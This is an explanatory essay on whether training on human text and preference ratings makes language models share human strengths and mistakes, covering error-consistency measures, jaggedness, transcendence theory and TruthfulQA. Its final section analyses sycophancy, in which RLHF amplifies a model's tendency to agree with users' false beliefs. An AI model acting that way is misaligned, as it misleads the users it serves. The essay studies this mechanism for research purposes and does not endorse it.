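# Does Learning from Human Judgment Give AI Models Human-Like Strengths and Blind Spots?

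## How models learn from people, and what a human-shaped profile would mean

A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it by giving it examples, scoring its output and adjusting billions of internal numbers until the scores improve, rather than by writing its abilities by hand. People wrote most of the web pages, books and computer code in the training text, and developers also use people's judgments of models' answers in training.

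A system's capability profile is the pattern of what it does well and badly. A human-shaped profile is one whose strengths, weaknesses and typical mistakes resemble those of people, and it would be natural to expect a model that learns from people to have one. People often assume such a profile when they judge AI in everyday life. An employer who sees an accountant handle a difficult tax return can assume that the accountant also adds up columns correctly. The employer also has some idea of which mistakes to look for. With a model, those assumptions are safe only to the extent that its profile is human-shaped.

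### What people contribute at each stage of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. This is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training program then changes the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is correct, so predicting a common misspelling lowers it as much as predicting an accurate date.

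The fullest public account of the process is for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and the intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources and including a new collection of academic PDFs. The larger model took about 56 days to train. About 47 of those were spent on the base model, the version that can continue a text but has had no training as an assistant. Even the base model was trained on more than ordinary human writing, because late in its training the developers added 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, including example instructions and written-out reasoning.

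Commercial developers disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include web pages, conversations with ChatGPT users (subject to their privacy settings), work samples that experienced professionals wrote for the purpose, and synthetic text from OpenAI's earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The summary does not give the share of each source, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the text people wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists a similar mixture, including synthetic data from other models. Some of the human influence on current models therefore comes through older models that learned from people.

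A base model that receives a question may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning corrects this with examples of requests and good responses. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, the model still learns by predicting the next token, now on these pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for today's assistants. The team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who at this stage showed the model what to do by writing good answers to about 13,000 prompts.

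In preference training, people only tell the model which answer they like better. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Since nobody can rank every answer a model will give, the researchers then used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human rater. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 1 means 73%. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

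Contractors preferred the new model's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version of the new model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Raters who had produced none of the training data favoured the new models at about the same rate. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the model had learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

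The human part of this stage has since become harder to identify. Some developers drop the reward model and train directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, a method called direct preference optimization. A model can write the answers, choose between them, or do both. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's developers used about 4.9 million GPU hours to generate synthetic data for both instruction tuning and preference training. Anthropic still pays crowd workers to select preferred answers, but it also trains its models toward the values in a constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.

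The newest major part of training uses checkable rewards, where a fixed rule replaces the reward model. For example, a program runs the model's code against tests or compares its final answer with the known solution, and the reward is typically all or nothing. People choose the problems and write the checker, but they don't demonstrate solutions, and the model's steps don't have to make sense to anyone or even be readable. Developers use this general kind of reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), such models learn to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes".

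Training with checkable rewards gives a model more room to depart from human habits than any other stage, although it usually starts from a model that has already absorbed them. Two generations of Olmo illustrate how far a profile can move. Olmo 3.1 Think, a reasoning model, scored 78.1 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while Olmo 2 Instruct, an older model of the same size, scored 0.9. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the newer model scored lower, at 30.9 against 37.2. Ettinger and colleagues changed the data and methods at every stage between the two, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of checkable rewards. To help isolate it, they also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which is trained with checkable rewards directly from the base model, without instruction tuning or preference training.

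### Four meanings of "human-like"

People who call a model human-like may mean that it is as skilled as people, that the same tasks are hard for it, that it gives the same wrong answers, or that it works the same way inside. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Given ten multiplication problems of increasing length, a typical person might get the seven shortest right and miss the three longest, each time by forgetting to carry a digit.

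- A calculator with a damaged memory gets the seven longest right and prints nonsense for the three shortest. It matches the person's score and nothing else.
- A weak language model is usually right on the two shortest problems and produces unrelated numbers more and more often after that. It shares the person's order of difficulty, at a much lower level of skill.
- A lookup program holds a copy of the person's three wrong answers and prints zero for the other seven problems. Its score is nil, it finds nothing easier than anything else, and it reproduces every one of the person's mistakes.
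- A program that carries out the same pencil-and-paper steps as the person, without slips, gets all ten right. Only the process is the same.

When a developer announces that a model has matched doctors on an exam, we learn how well it scored, but not whether it missed the same questions that doctors miss. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*: a system can be human-level on average and still have a profile of strengths and weaknesses quite unlike a person's.

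Inner process is the hardest of the four to infer from outside. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two ways of sorting a list that always produce the same output through different steps. So matching behaviour, mistakes included, can't prove a matching process. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that if two solvers fail on unrelated items, they are not using the same strategy. That seems too strong as a general rule. The slip-free multiplier above uses the person's method but makes none of the person's errors, and two people who use the same method but slip at random would also fail on different problems. The inference is sound when errors come from the strategy itself rather than from lapses in carrying it out.

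### Measuring difficulty, bias and shared mistakes

Overall accuracy measures how skilled a model is. To compare which items people and the model find harder, researchers calculate the share of people who got each item right and the share of the model's attempts at it that were right. They then rank the items by each share and correlate the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Suppose people get four problems right 95%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, and a model gets them right 50%, 40%, 20% and 5% of the time. The correlation is 1 because the order is the same, although the model is far worse on every problem. If the model's first two scores were swapped, the correlation would drop to 0.8.

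In practice, a model can be more accurate than people without closely matching them on which items are harder. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of image recognition, correlated whether models got each item right with the share of people who did (using an ordinary correlation, not a rank correlation). The correlation was 0.53 for SigLIP, an image model that was more accurate than the human panel, and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

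Psychologists use a different method to measure cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from a standard of good judgment. They ask one group a neutral question and another group the same question with something irrelevant added. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) applies this method to models. In the paper's example, the control prompt is a question about how much funding to allocate to a purpose. The treatment prompt adds a question before it about whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the average treatment answer minus the average control answer, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the answers moved in the direction people's answers typically move, which in this example is toward 74%.

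The score shows the direction of the effect, but only human data on the same prompts can establish whether its size is also human-like. A score near zero is ambiguous, because a model that answers at random also averages out to zero.

For shared mistakes the standard measure is error consistency: how far two solvers fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it to compare people with image-recognition networks. They borrowed Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two raters agree:

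κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two solvers agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share of items on which they would agree if their errors were independent, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) for solvers with accuracies p and q. Correcting for it matters because accurate solvers agree on most items even when their errors are independent. At 95% accuracy each, two such solvers would still agree on 90.5% of items.

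Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 questions and a model on 90, and they agree on 80.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the observed 80% is only 6 percentage points higher. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. The two share 5 misses, where chance would give 2.

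The overlap is largest when the person also missed all 10 of the questions that the model got wrong. The person still misses 10 questions that the model gets right, so they agree on 90, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26, or 0.62. It can't go higher because the accuracies differ. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two solvers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the same level of agreement. They also show that this interpretation fails when accuracies differ. If one solver is perfect, kappa is 0 whatever the other does.

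This complicates the study of strong models because, as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) also notes, a model's kappa with people has to approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. A falling kappa may mean that a model's mistakes have become less like people's, or only that it makes fewer of them. Klein and colleagues recommend test items that people get right about half the time, which removes the distortion. They also warn that kappa estimates are noisy. In their simulations, with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items. When they accounted for this noise, the broad gap between people and vision models remained, but many published rankings of one vision model over another did not hold up.

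A kappa of 1 isn't a sensible target for a model, since people don't fail on identical items either. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average kappa was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, pairs of people on the panel averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. A model's kappa with people is therefore most informative when compared with the kappa between people.

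The formal definition in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) counts two solvers as jointly incorrect whenever both miss the right label, even if one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a lorry. Kappa therefore measures whether they fail on the same cases, but checking whether they give the same wrong answer requires comparing the answers themselves.

### Jaggedness

All these measures work item by item. For whole areas of ability the common word is jaggedness, unevenness in a model's abilities as measured against what people find equally hard. A model that proves theorems and fails at a child's puzzle is jagged. Morris and colleagues, whose Google DeepMind preprint Stanford hosts, call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept": a model looks jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses are alien to ours. No single person is equally good at everything, so they compare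 models with averages over many people. A model with the same peaks and valleys as that average counts as smooth. (Whether people are a fair yardstick for machines at all is a matter of dispute.)

Any such comparison needs a list of abilities, and Morris and colleagues propose three ways to draw one up. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, is short, with ten to twenty headings in the leading psychological theories. But it may leave out skills that people lack, and nobody has shown that a model's score on a memory test predicts its usefulness at work. A list of practical skills, such as coding or writing, is easier for users to interpret, but the existing inventories are unwieldy, and one European list has about 14,000 entries. A list of the tasks people actually use models for suits policymakers but always lags behind current use.

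The next step puts every task on a common scale by subtracting the human average from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. Morris and colleagues clip it at a limit, for instance 3 in either direction, so that one extremely superhuman skill doesn't outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these z-scores across tasks. J is 0 for a model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below.

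The paper illustrates this with two older Google models and two tests. On the 2025 AIME, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 (standard deviation 3.5), for a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it solved 41% against a human average of 64.2%, for a z-score of −1.02. These z-scores give a J of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 on the AIME and 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1, so J fell to 0.91. The newer model was better at both tasks and smoother, because it improved most on ARC-AGI-1, where the older model was weaker.

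Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as a worked example. But the example shows that J depends on who sets the human baseline. The people who sit the AIME are strong mathematics students, whereas the puzzle baseline is not an expert one. If ordinary adults had set the mathematics baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro would presumably have reached the limit of 3, and J would have been 2.01 instead of 1.50, with no change in the model. Clipping scores at 3 can also hide unevenness. A model 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 40 above at another gets a 3 for both and looks perfectly smooth, which is a growing problem as models pass human experts in more fields. And since J compares whole tasks, a low value doesn't show whether the model finds the same questions hard as people do within each task, or makes the same mistakes on them.

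Morris and colleagues also distinguish benchmarked jaggedness, which tests measure, from perceived jaggedness, which users experience. The two can differ because users vary in how well they write prompts, or because the tests don't resemble the work people use models for. They offer only conjectures about what causes jaggedness. More or different pretraining data might smooth a model's profile, while instruction tuning and checkable rewards might make it more jagged by pushing the model toward high scores on specific goals.

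## Theory: what a model keeps and loses when it imitates many people

The argument that imitation gives a model human-like strengths and blind spots assumes that the training text records human competence, including its limits and errors, and that training makes the model reproduce that text. If both are true, a model should be good at what people are good at, repeat their mistakes, and stop improving at about the level of the people who wrote the text.

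Neither premise is quite right. The text comes from millions of people who know different things, so a model that reproduces all of it isn't imitating any one person. Some of the text also records things its writers couldn't have worked out, such as experimental results that nobody could have predicted. Pretraining teaches a model how likely each continuation is, but that doesn't settle which answer it will give when people answer a question in several different ways.

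### What happens to errors in a crowd

Suppose 100 people answer the same question. Forty are right, and the other 60 split evenly among six wrong answers. A model that learns these proportions perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each wrong answer 10%. If it always picks the most likely answer, it is always right. If the 60 people instead share one misconception and all give the same wrong answer, that answer has a probability of 60%, and a model that picks the most likely answer is always wrong.

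Whoever runs the model controls this choice with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model gives each answer as often as its learned probability indicates. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest answer, usually by raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and then rescaling. Near 0 the model always gives the likeliest answer. For the 100 writers, the chance of a right answer changes as follows:

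| Temperature | The 60 scatter over six wrong answers | The 60 share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A model that learns to give the most common answer drops the errors people make independently but consistently repeats the errors most people share. It can therefore end up with more misconceptions than the typical person it learned from. If 60% of people believe each of twenty myths, but a different 60% for each myth, the average person believes twelve of them and the model repeats all twenty.

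Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the favourable outcome a name and a formal definition. They imagine k experts, where fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A randomly chosen expert answers each training question. With unlimited data, the model that minimises the pretraining penalty learns the average of the experts:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

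A reward function scores every answer, and R(f) is the average reward f earns on a set of test questions. Transcendence means that R(model) > max R(fᵢ), so the model has to beat the best expert, not just the average one.

At temperature 1 this can't happen. The model's reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, and an average is never higher than its highest member. If three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model scores 60%. Any gain has to come from a lower temperature, which works like a majority vote among the experts. The vote can even improve on a single expert who knows the right answers but slips at random, because the right answer is still the commonest. (Experiments that train a strong model on a weaker model's labels rest on a similar hope.)

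Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained three small networks to predict the next move in written records of human games, without telling them the rules. The networks learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. With the temperature near 0, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this pattern if weak players lose mainly through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

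The third network did not surpass its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, which fits the explanation, though three networks are too few to establish it. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a vote only removes errors, and is not evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could.

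Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this route skill denoising. They tested it on a network of real facts in which they had replaced the names with fictional ones, so that the model could not have learned the answers beforehand. Each simulated expert had a fixed share of the facts right. For the rest, it gave a wrong entity of the right type, such as another country, and the experts' errors were independent of one another. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

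This result depends on the experts making different mistakes. For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right answer, and the other 80 are spread across many wrong ones. If those 80 had all named the same wrong country, that country would have won the vote.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the two kinds of error directly. The experiment used 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared in the training text once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the probability, out of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have written:

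share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only copied the frequencies would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed the consistent false rule. Most of the shortfall from 50% came from differences in solution length. So training itself modestly favoured the truth when the errors were unpredictable, but not when they followed a rule. When the models wrote their own answers, those that had seen random errors got 52.8% right and those that had seen the false rule got 35.5%. Part of that gap may come from the voting effect, since scattered errors can leave the right answer as the most common one even if its share hasn't grown.

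Krestnikov also varied the proportions. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule and 40% were correct, as in the example of the 100 writers, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed the false rule, it did so in 90% of pairs. In the idealised theory both figures would be 100%. Real training also favoured the majority's answer, but less consistently.

The contrast between random and consistent errors also appeared in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, still far smaller than commercial ones. But on the main set of problems, models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, was less preferred than the correct answer, and Krestnikov cannot explain why. An earlier version of the paper attributed the preference for truth to compression, the idea that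 random errors take more information to store than a rule does. Krestnikov withdrew that claim after further tests failed to support it.

### When experts write more than others do

A model learns from what people write, and some people write more about a topic than others. The correct answer can therefore be the most common one in the text even when most people share a misconception. If the 40 well-informed people in the example write two articles each and the 60 misinformed people write one each, the text contains 80 correct statements and 60 false ones.

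Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. For two experts a and b, they prove that it can work only if

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here rₐ(x) is how well expert a answers question x, g(a|x) is the probability that a text about x comes from expert a, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, experts who answer a question better must also tend to write more of the texts about it.

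Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 10% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. If each writes 90% of the texts in their own field, a model that copies the mixture gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% right in both fields. Each expert averages 50% across the two fields, so the model beats both of them even at temperature 1. This is impossible when every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

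In the invented world, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved as the experts kept more closely to what they knew. But all the experts in these runs kept fairly closely to what they knew, unlike many people who write on the internet. The researchers also seem to have created each expert's wrong beliefs separately, so the experiment doesn't show how well selection works when most writers share a misconception.

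*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), a small study of myths about autism, found that people answered 36.2% of 28 items incorrectly, while a group of older models answered 44.8% incorrectly. The best model, GPT-4, was wrong on 41.6%. The models did better than people on myths that the scientific literature has widely debunked, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. People did better on items about feelings and schooling, such as the claim that autistic people have no empathy. About a fifth of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, and the study suggests that this experience may have taught them things that a model can't learn from text. The error rates are weak evidence about current models, but the split between the two kinds of myth is what we would expect if a model's beliefs depend on who writes about a subject and how much.

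The last of Abreu and colleagues' three routes, skill generalization, covers questions that no single expert can answer. One person may know who composed a song, and another where that composer was born. A model that learned from both could say where the song's composer was born. This requires the facts to fit together in a common structure, and the training text must contain enough examples of combining facts for the model to learn how.

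Combining what different experts know proved much harder than voting or selection. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on single facts and on up to 80,000 examples that combined two facts from the same expert's field. It recalled single facts almost perfectly. On questions that combined facts from two different experts, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it above 60%. Once the model writes down that step, each remaining step is a fact that some expert knows, so the problem becomes one of selection. Reasoning models routinely write out such steps, so they should be better at combining what different people know.

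### TruthfulQA as a test of learned misconceptions

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for shared errors in the models of the time. They defined an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely given the training text, and wrote 817 questions to elicit such answers. One question was "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The smallest version of GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

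The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, the reverse of the usual pattern. This makes sense if the larger models had learned the text better, including its myths.

Odd phrasing might also explain the failures, because Lin and colleagues had thrown out questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly and might have been left with ones whose wording confused models. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference to the scores. Both results suggest that the myths themselves caused most of the failures.

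The human score comes from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, so it doesn't show how many people believe each myth or whether people repeat the same myths as the models. The models did repeat far more popular falsehoods than this one careful participant.

The pattern has since changed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reported that the most capable models now often had the highest scores, and that even base models seemed to improve with size. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that training after pretraining removes many misconceptions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also states that base models may repeat factual errors from their training text and that later training reduces common misconceptions.

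The new version of the test offers a choice between one true and one false answer. *KatotohananQA* (Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee, 2025) used it to test seven models, which newer ones have since overtaken. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.9%, GPT-5 97.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 97.3% and DeepSeek V3 84.7%. The seven models averaged 98.9% on conspiracy theories and 95.5% on superstitions. They did worst on questions outside the classic myths, such as those that make it easy to confuse one person with another, where they averaged 79.5%.

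These scores overstate what the models know. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple statistical classifier could pick out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. It used only six features of the wording, chiefly the number of negations. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a small language model, trained to choose from the answers alone, reached 83%. Style could therefore account for much of a score of 85%. Scores of 97% are harder to explain that way, but the questions have been public since 2021, and the models may have been trained on them.

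Nery and colleagues also translated the test into Filipino, a language with far less training text. GPT-5's score didn't change, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94.7% to 68.5%, and DeepSeek V3 fell to 57.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the drop may be because the models are worse at Filipino in general, but a model that avoids a myth in English still may not avoid it in another language.

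TruthfulQA supports the claim that models pick up shared errors from text, since early models repeated popular myths and the better imitators repeated more of them. It also shows that developers can remove many of the errors models learn by imitation, at least the famous, known ones. Errors that most people don't recognise would be harder to remove, because few people would know to correct them.

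### Predicting text is a different task from writing it

Transcendence theory treats training as imitation and describes what a model can achieve by imitating many experts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the word "imitation". In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting a text is often harder than producing it, so the training task doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote the text.

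One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the two primes. A person can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model that predicts the line from left to right has to factor 8633. As the primes get longer, factoring soon becomes infeasible, while multiplying remains easy. Yudkowsky also uses the results section of a scientific paper as an example. The scientists ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, but a perfect predictor would have to foresee the outcome. Writers also spend hours on passages that a model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per word.

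The argument also applies to mistakes. To predict how a student will finish a wrong proof, a model has to anticipate the error, which is different from being prone to it. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone she knows well and can reproduce that person's mistakes without sharing them. If this is right, a base model's wrong answer doesn't prove that it has a blind spot, because the model may be continuing the text as a mistaken person would. The same model might answer correctly if told to answer as an expert.

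Yudkowsky concludes that the training task doesn't top out at human intelligence, and that it would be surprising if models trained on so different a task ended up thinking as people do. Readers who replied to the post largely accepted the first conclusion. A model that already predicted text as well as any person could still lower its penalty by predicting better, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was the intended meaning. But this shows only that better prediction would be rewarded, not how far a network of a given size will get or which abilities it will acquire first.

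The conclusion about thinking is weaker. One reader objected that it infers something about the trained system from a fact about the training task. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly argues that a person predicts the next sensation in the same sense that a model predicts the next token, and that this description doesn't capture how either of them thinks. A different training task makes different methods possible but doesn't guarantee them. Where human methods are an efficient way to predict human text, training could well lead a model to similar ones.

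So the prediction argument implies that human ability need not limit a model's ability, but it leaves open whether the model's strengths and weaknesses will resemble a person's. The model could fail in ways no person would, and researchers have traced some failures on easy tasks to next-word prediction itself.

### Predictions that evidence can check

Together, these arguments predict different things for different kinds of error.

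- Where people make independent slips, such as miscopying a digit, a model should do better than they do. The mistakes it still makes should match no particular person's.
- Where most people who write about a subject share an error, a base model should give the same wrong answer, and at low temperature it should do so more consistently than people do. Later training should weaken the error if developers reward the right answer, and may leave it alone if the raters share the misconception.
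- A model should find a subject easy when knowledgeable people have written a lot about it, even if most people find it hard. Things that everyone can do and nobody writes down should be harder for it. The order of difficulty for people and models should then agree only where the two coincide.
- A system that learns without human examples should lack the errors that people pass on through text. If it makes the same mistakes as people anyway, the likelier cause is the problem itself, or limits that people and machines have in common.
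- Errors that hardly anyone makes, on subjects where the text is plentiful and mostly correct, would need another explanation, since neither copying people nor taking a vote among them would produce such errors.

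## Theory and experiment: what training for human approval selects

A model picks up human limits from text, and preference training adds a second set, because judging an answer is a different skill from producing one.

People can sometimes, but not always, judge answers they couldn't have produced. A student may be able to check a proof line by line without being able to find it, but a patient may be unable to tell a correct diagnosis from a confident wrong one. If ratings decide the reward, a mistake lowers the model's score only when raters notice it, whether or not they would have made it themselves. Preference training could therefore move a model's errors away from the ones people make and toward the ones people miss. It could also favour qualities that raters like but that have nothing to do with being right, such as a confident tone.

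Agreement with the user is another such quality. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user says or implies even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a slight liking for agreement among raters can become a strong habit in a model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training.)

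### How optimisation magnifies a slight preference

The explanation starts with the reward model. The usual formula for turning its scores into preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. If raters choose a with probability p, the formula fits when r(a) − r(b) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the belief. If they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, its score ends up higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

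The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original answers. In the ideal case the result is

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where π_base(y|x) is the probability that the model gave answer y to prompt x before this stage, and Z(x) rescales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β is the optimisation pressure. The higher it is, the more the scores count relative to the penalty.

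Suppose the model agreed with the false belief half the time before this stage. At β = 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(10 × 0.20), or about 7.4, so the model now agrees 7.4 / 8.4 = 88% of the time. Other values of β give the following shares of agreeing answers:

| β | Raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Raters choose correction 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
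| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% |

These values of β are only illustrations, since the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores. At β = 1 the model agrees exactly as often as the raters would like. At higher values it exaggerates their preference, much as a low temperature exaggerates whichever answer is most common among writers. If raters instead lean slightly toward the truth, strong optimisation makes the model far more truthful than their individual choices.

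The increase also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief to begin with. A model that started at 1% would rise to 7% at β = 10, because the odds grow by the same factor from a much lower base. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly disappears when the model was already confident of the right answer. Raters' bias therefore does the most damage where the model is unsure.

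The worked example assumes that every agreeing answer earns the same reward, and every correcting answer the same lower one. Real answers vary, and the general theorem allows for this:

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(β r)) / Z

A is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, and the covariance is taken over the answers the model gave before this stage. Agreement grows exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(β r) than corrections. When β is small, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. When β is large, a few answers with unusually high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose all agreeing answers score 0.2, and corrections score 0 except for one in a hundred, which scores 1. From an even split, agreement rises to 55% at β = 1 but falls to 3% at β = 10, where the high-scoring corrections make up most of the model's answers.

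### Where the reward gap comes from

Optimisation can only magnify a reward gap that the reward model has already learned, so Shapira and colleagues look for its source in the raters' choices. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they take the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the agreeing answer wins, and average over the pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap equals this average. If the fit is imperfect, a positive average still guarantees a reward for agreement, provided it is large enough compared with the error.

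The reward can favour correction even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They win 54% overall, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

Random errors, such as clicking the wrong button, average out over many labels, but errors that raters share remain, as they do in a crowd of writers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under strain, for instance after long exposure to distressing material, may favour answers that comfort and validate. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from people in this state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, however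 many labels the developer collects. The reward gap is only 0.12, but at β = 10 it would raise the comforting answer's probability from 50% to 77%. This is a hypothesis, and the paper has no direct evidence that strain changes raters' choices.

The evidence that raters like agreement is better. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may hold the same false belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason is important, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, but they don't test this.

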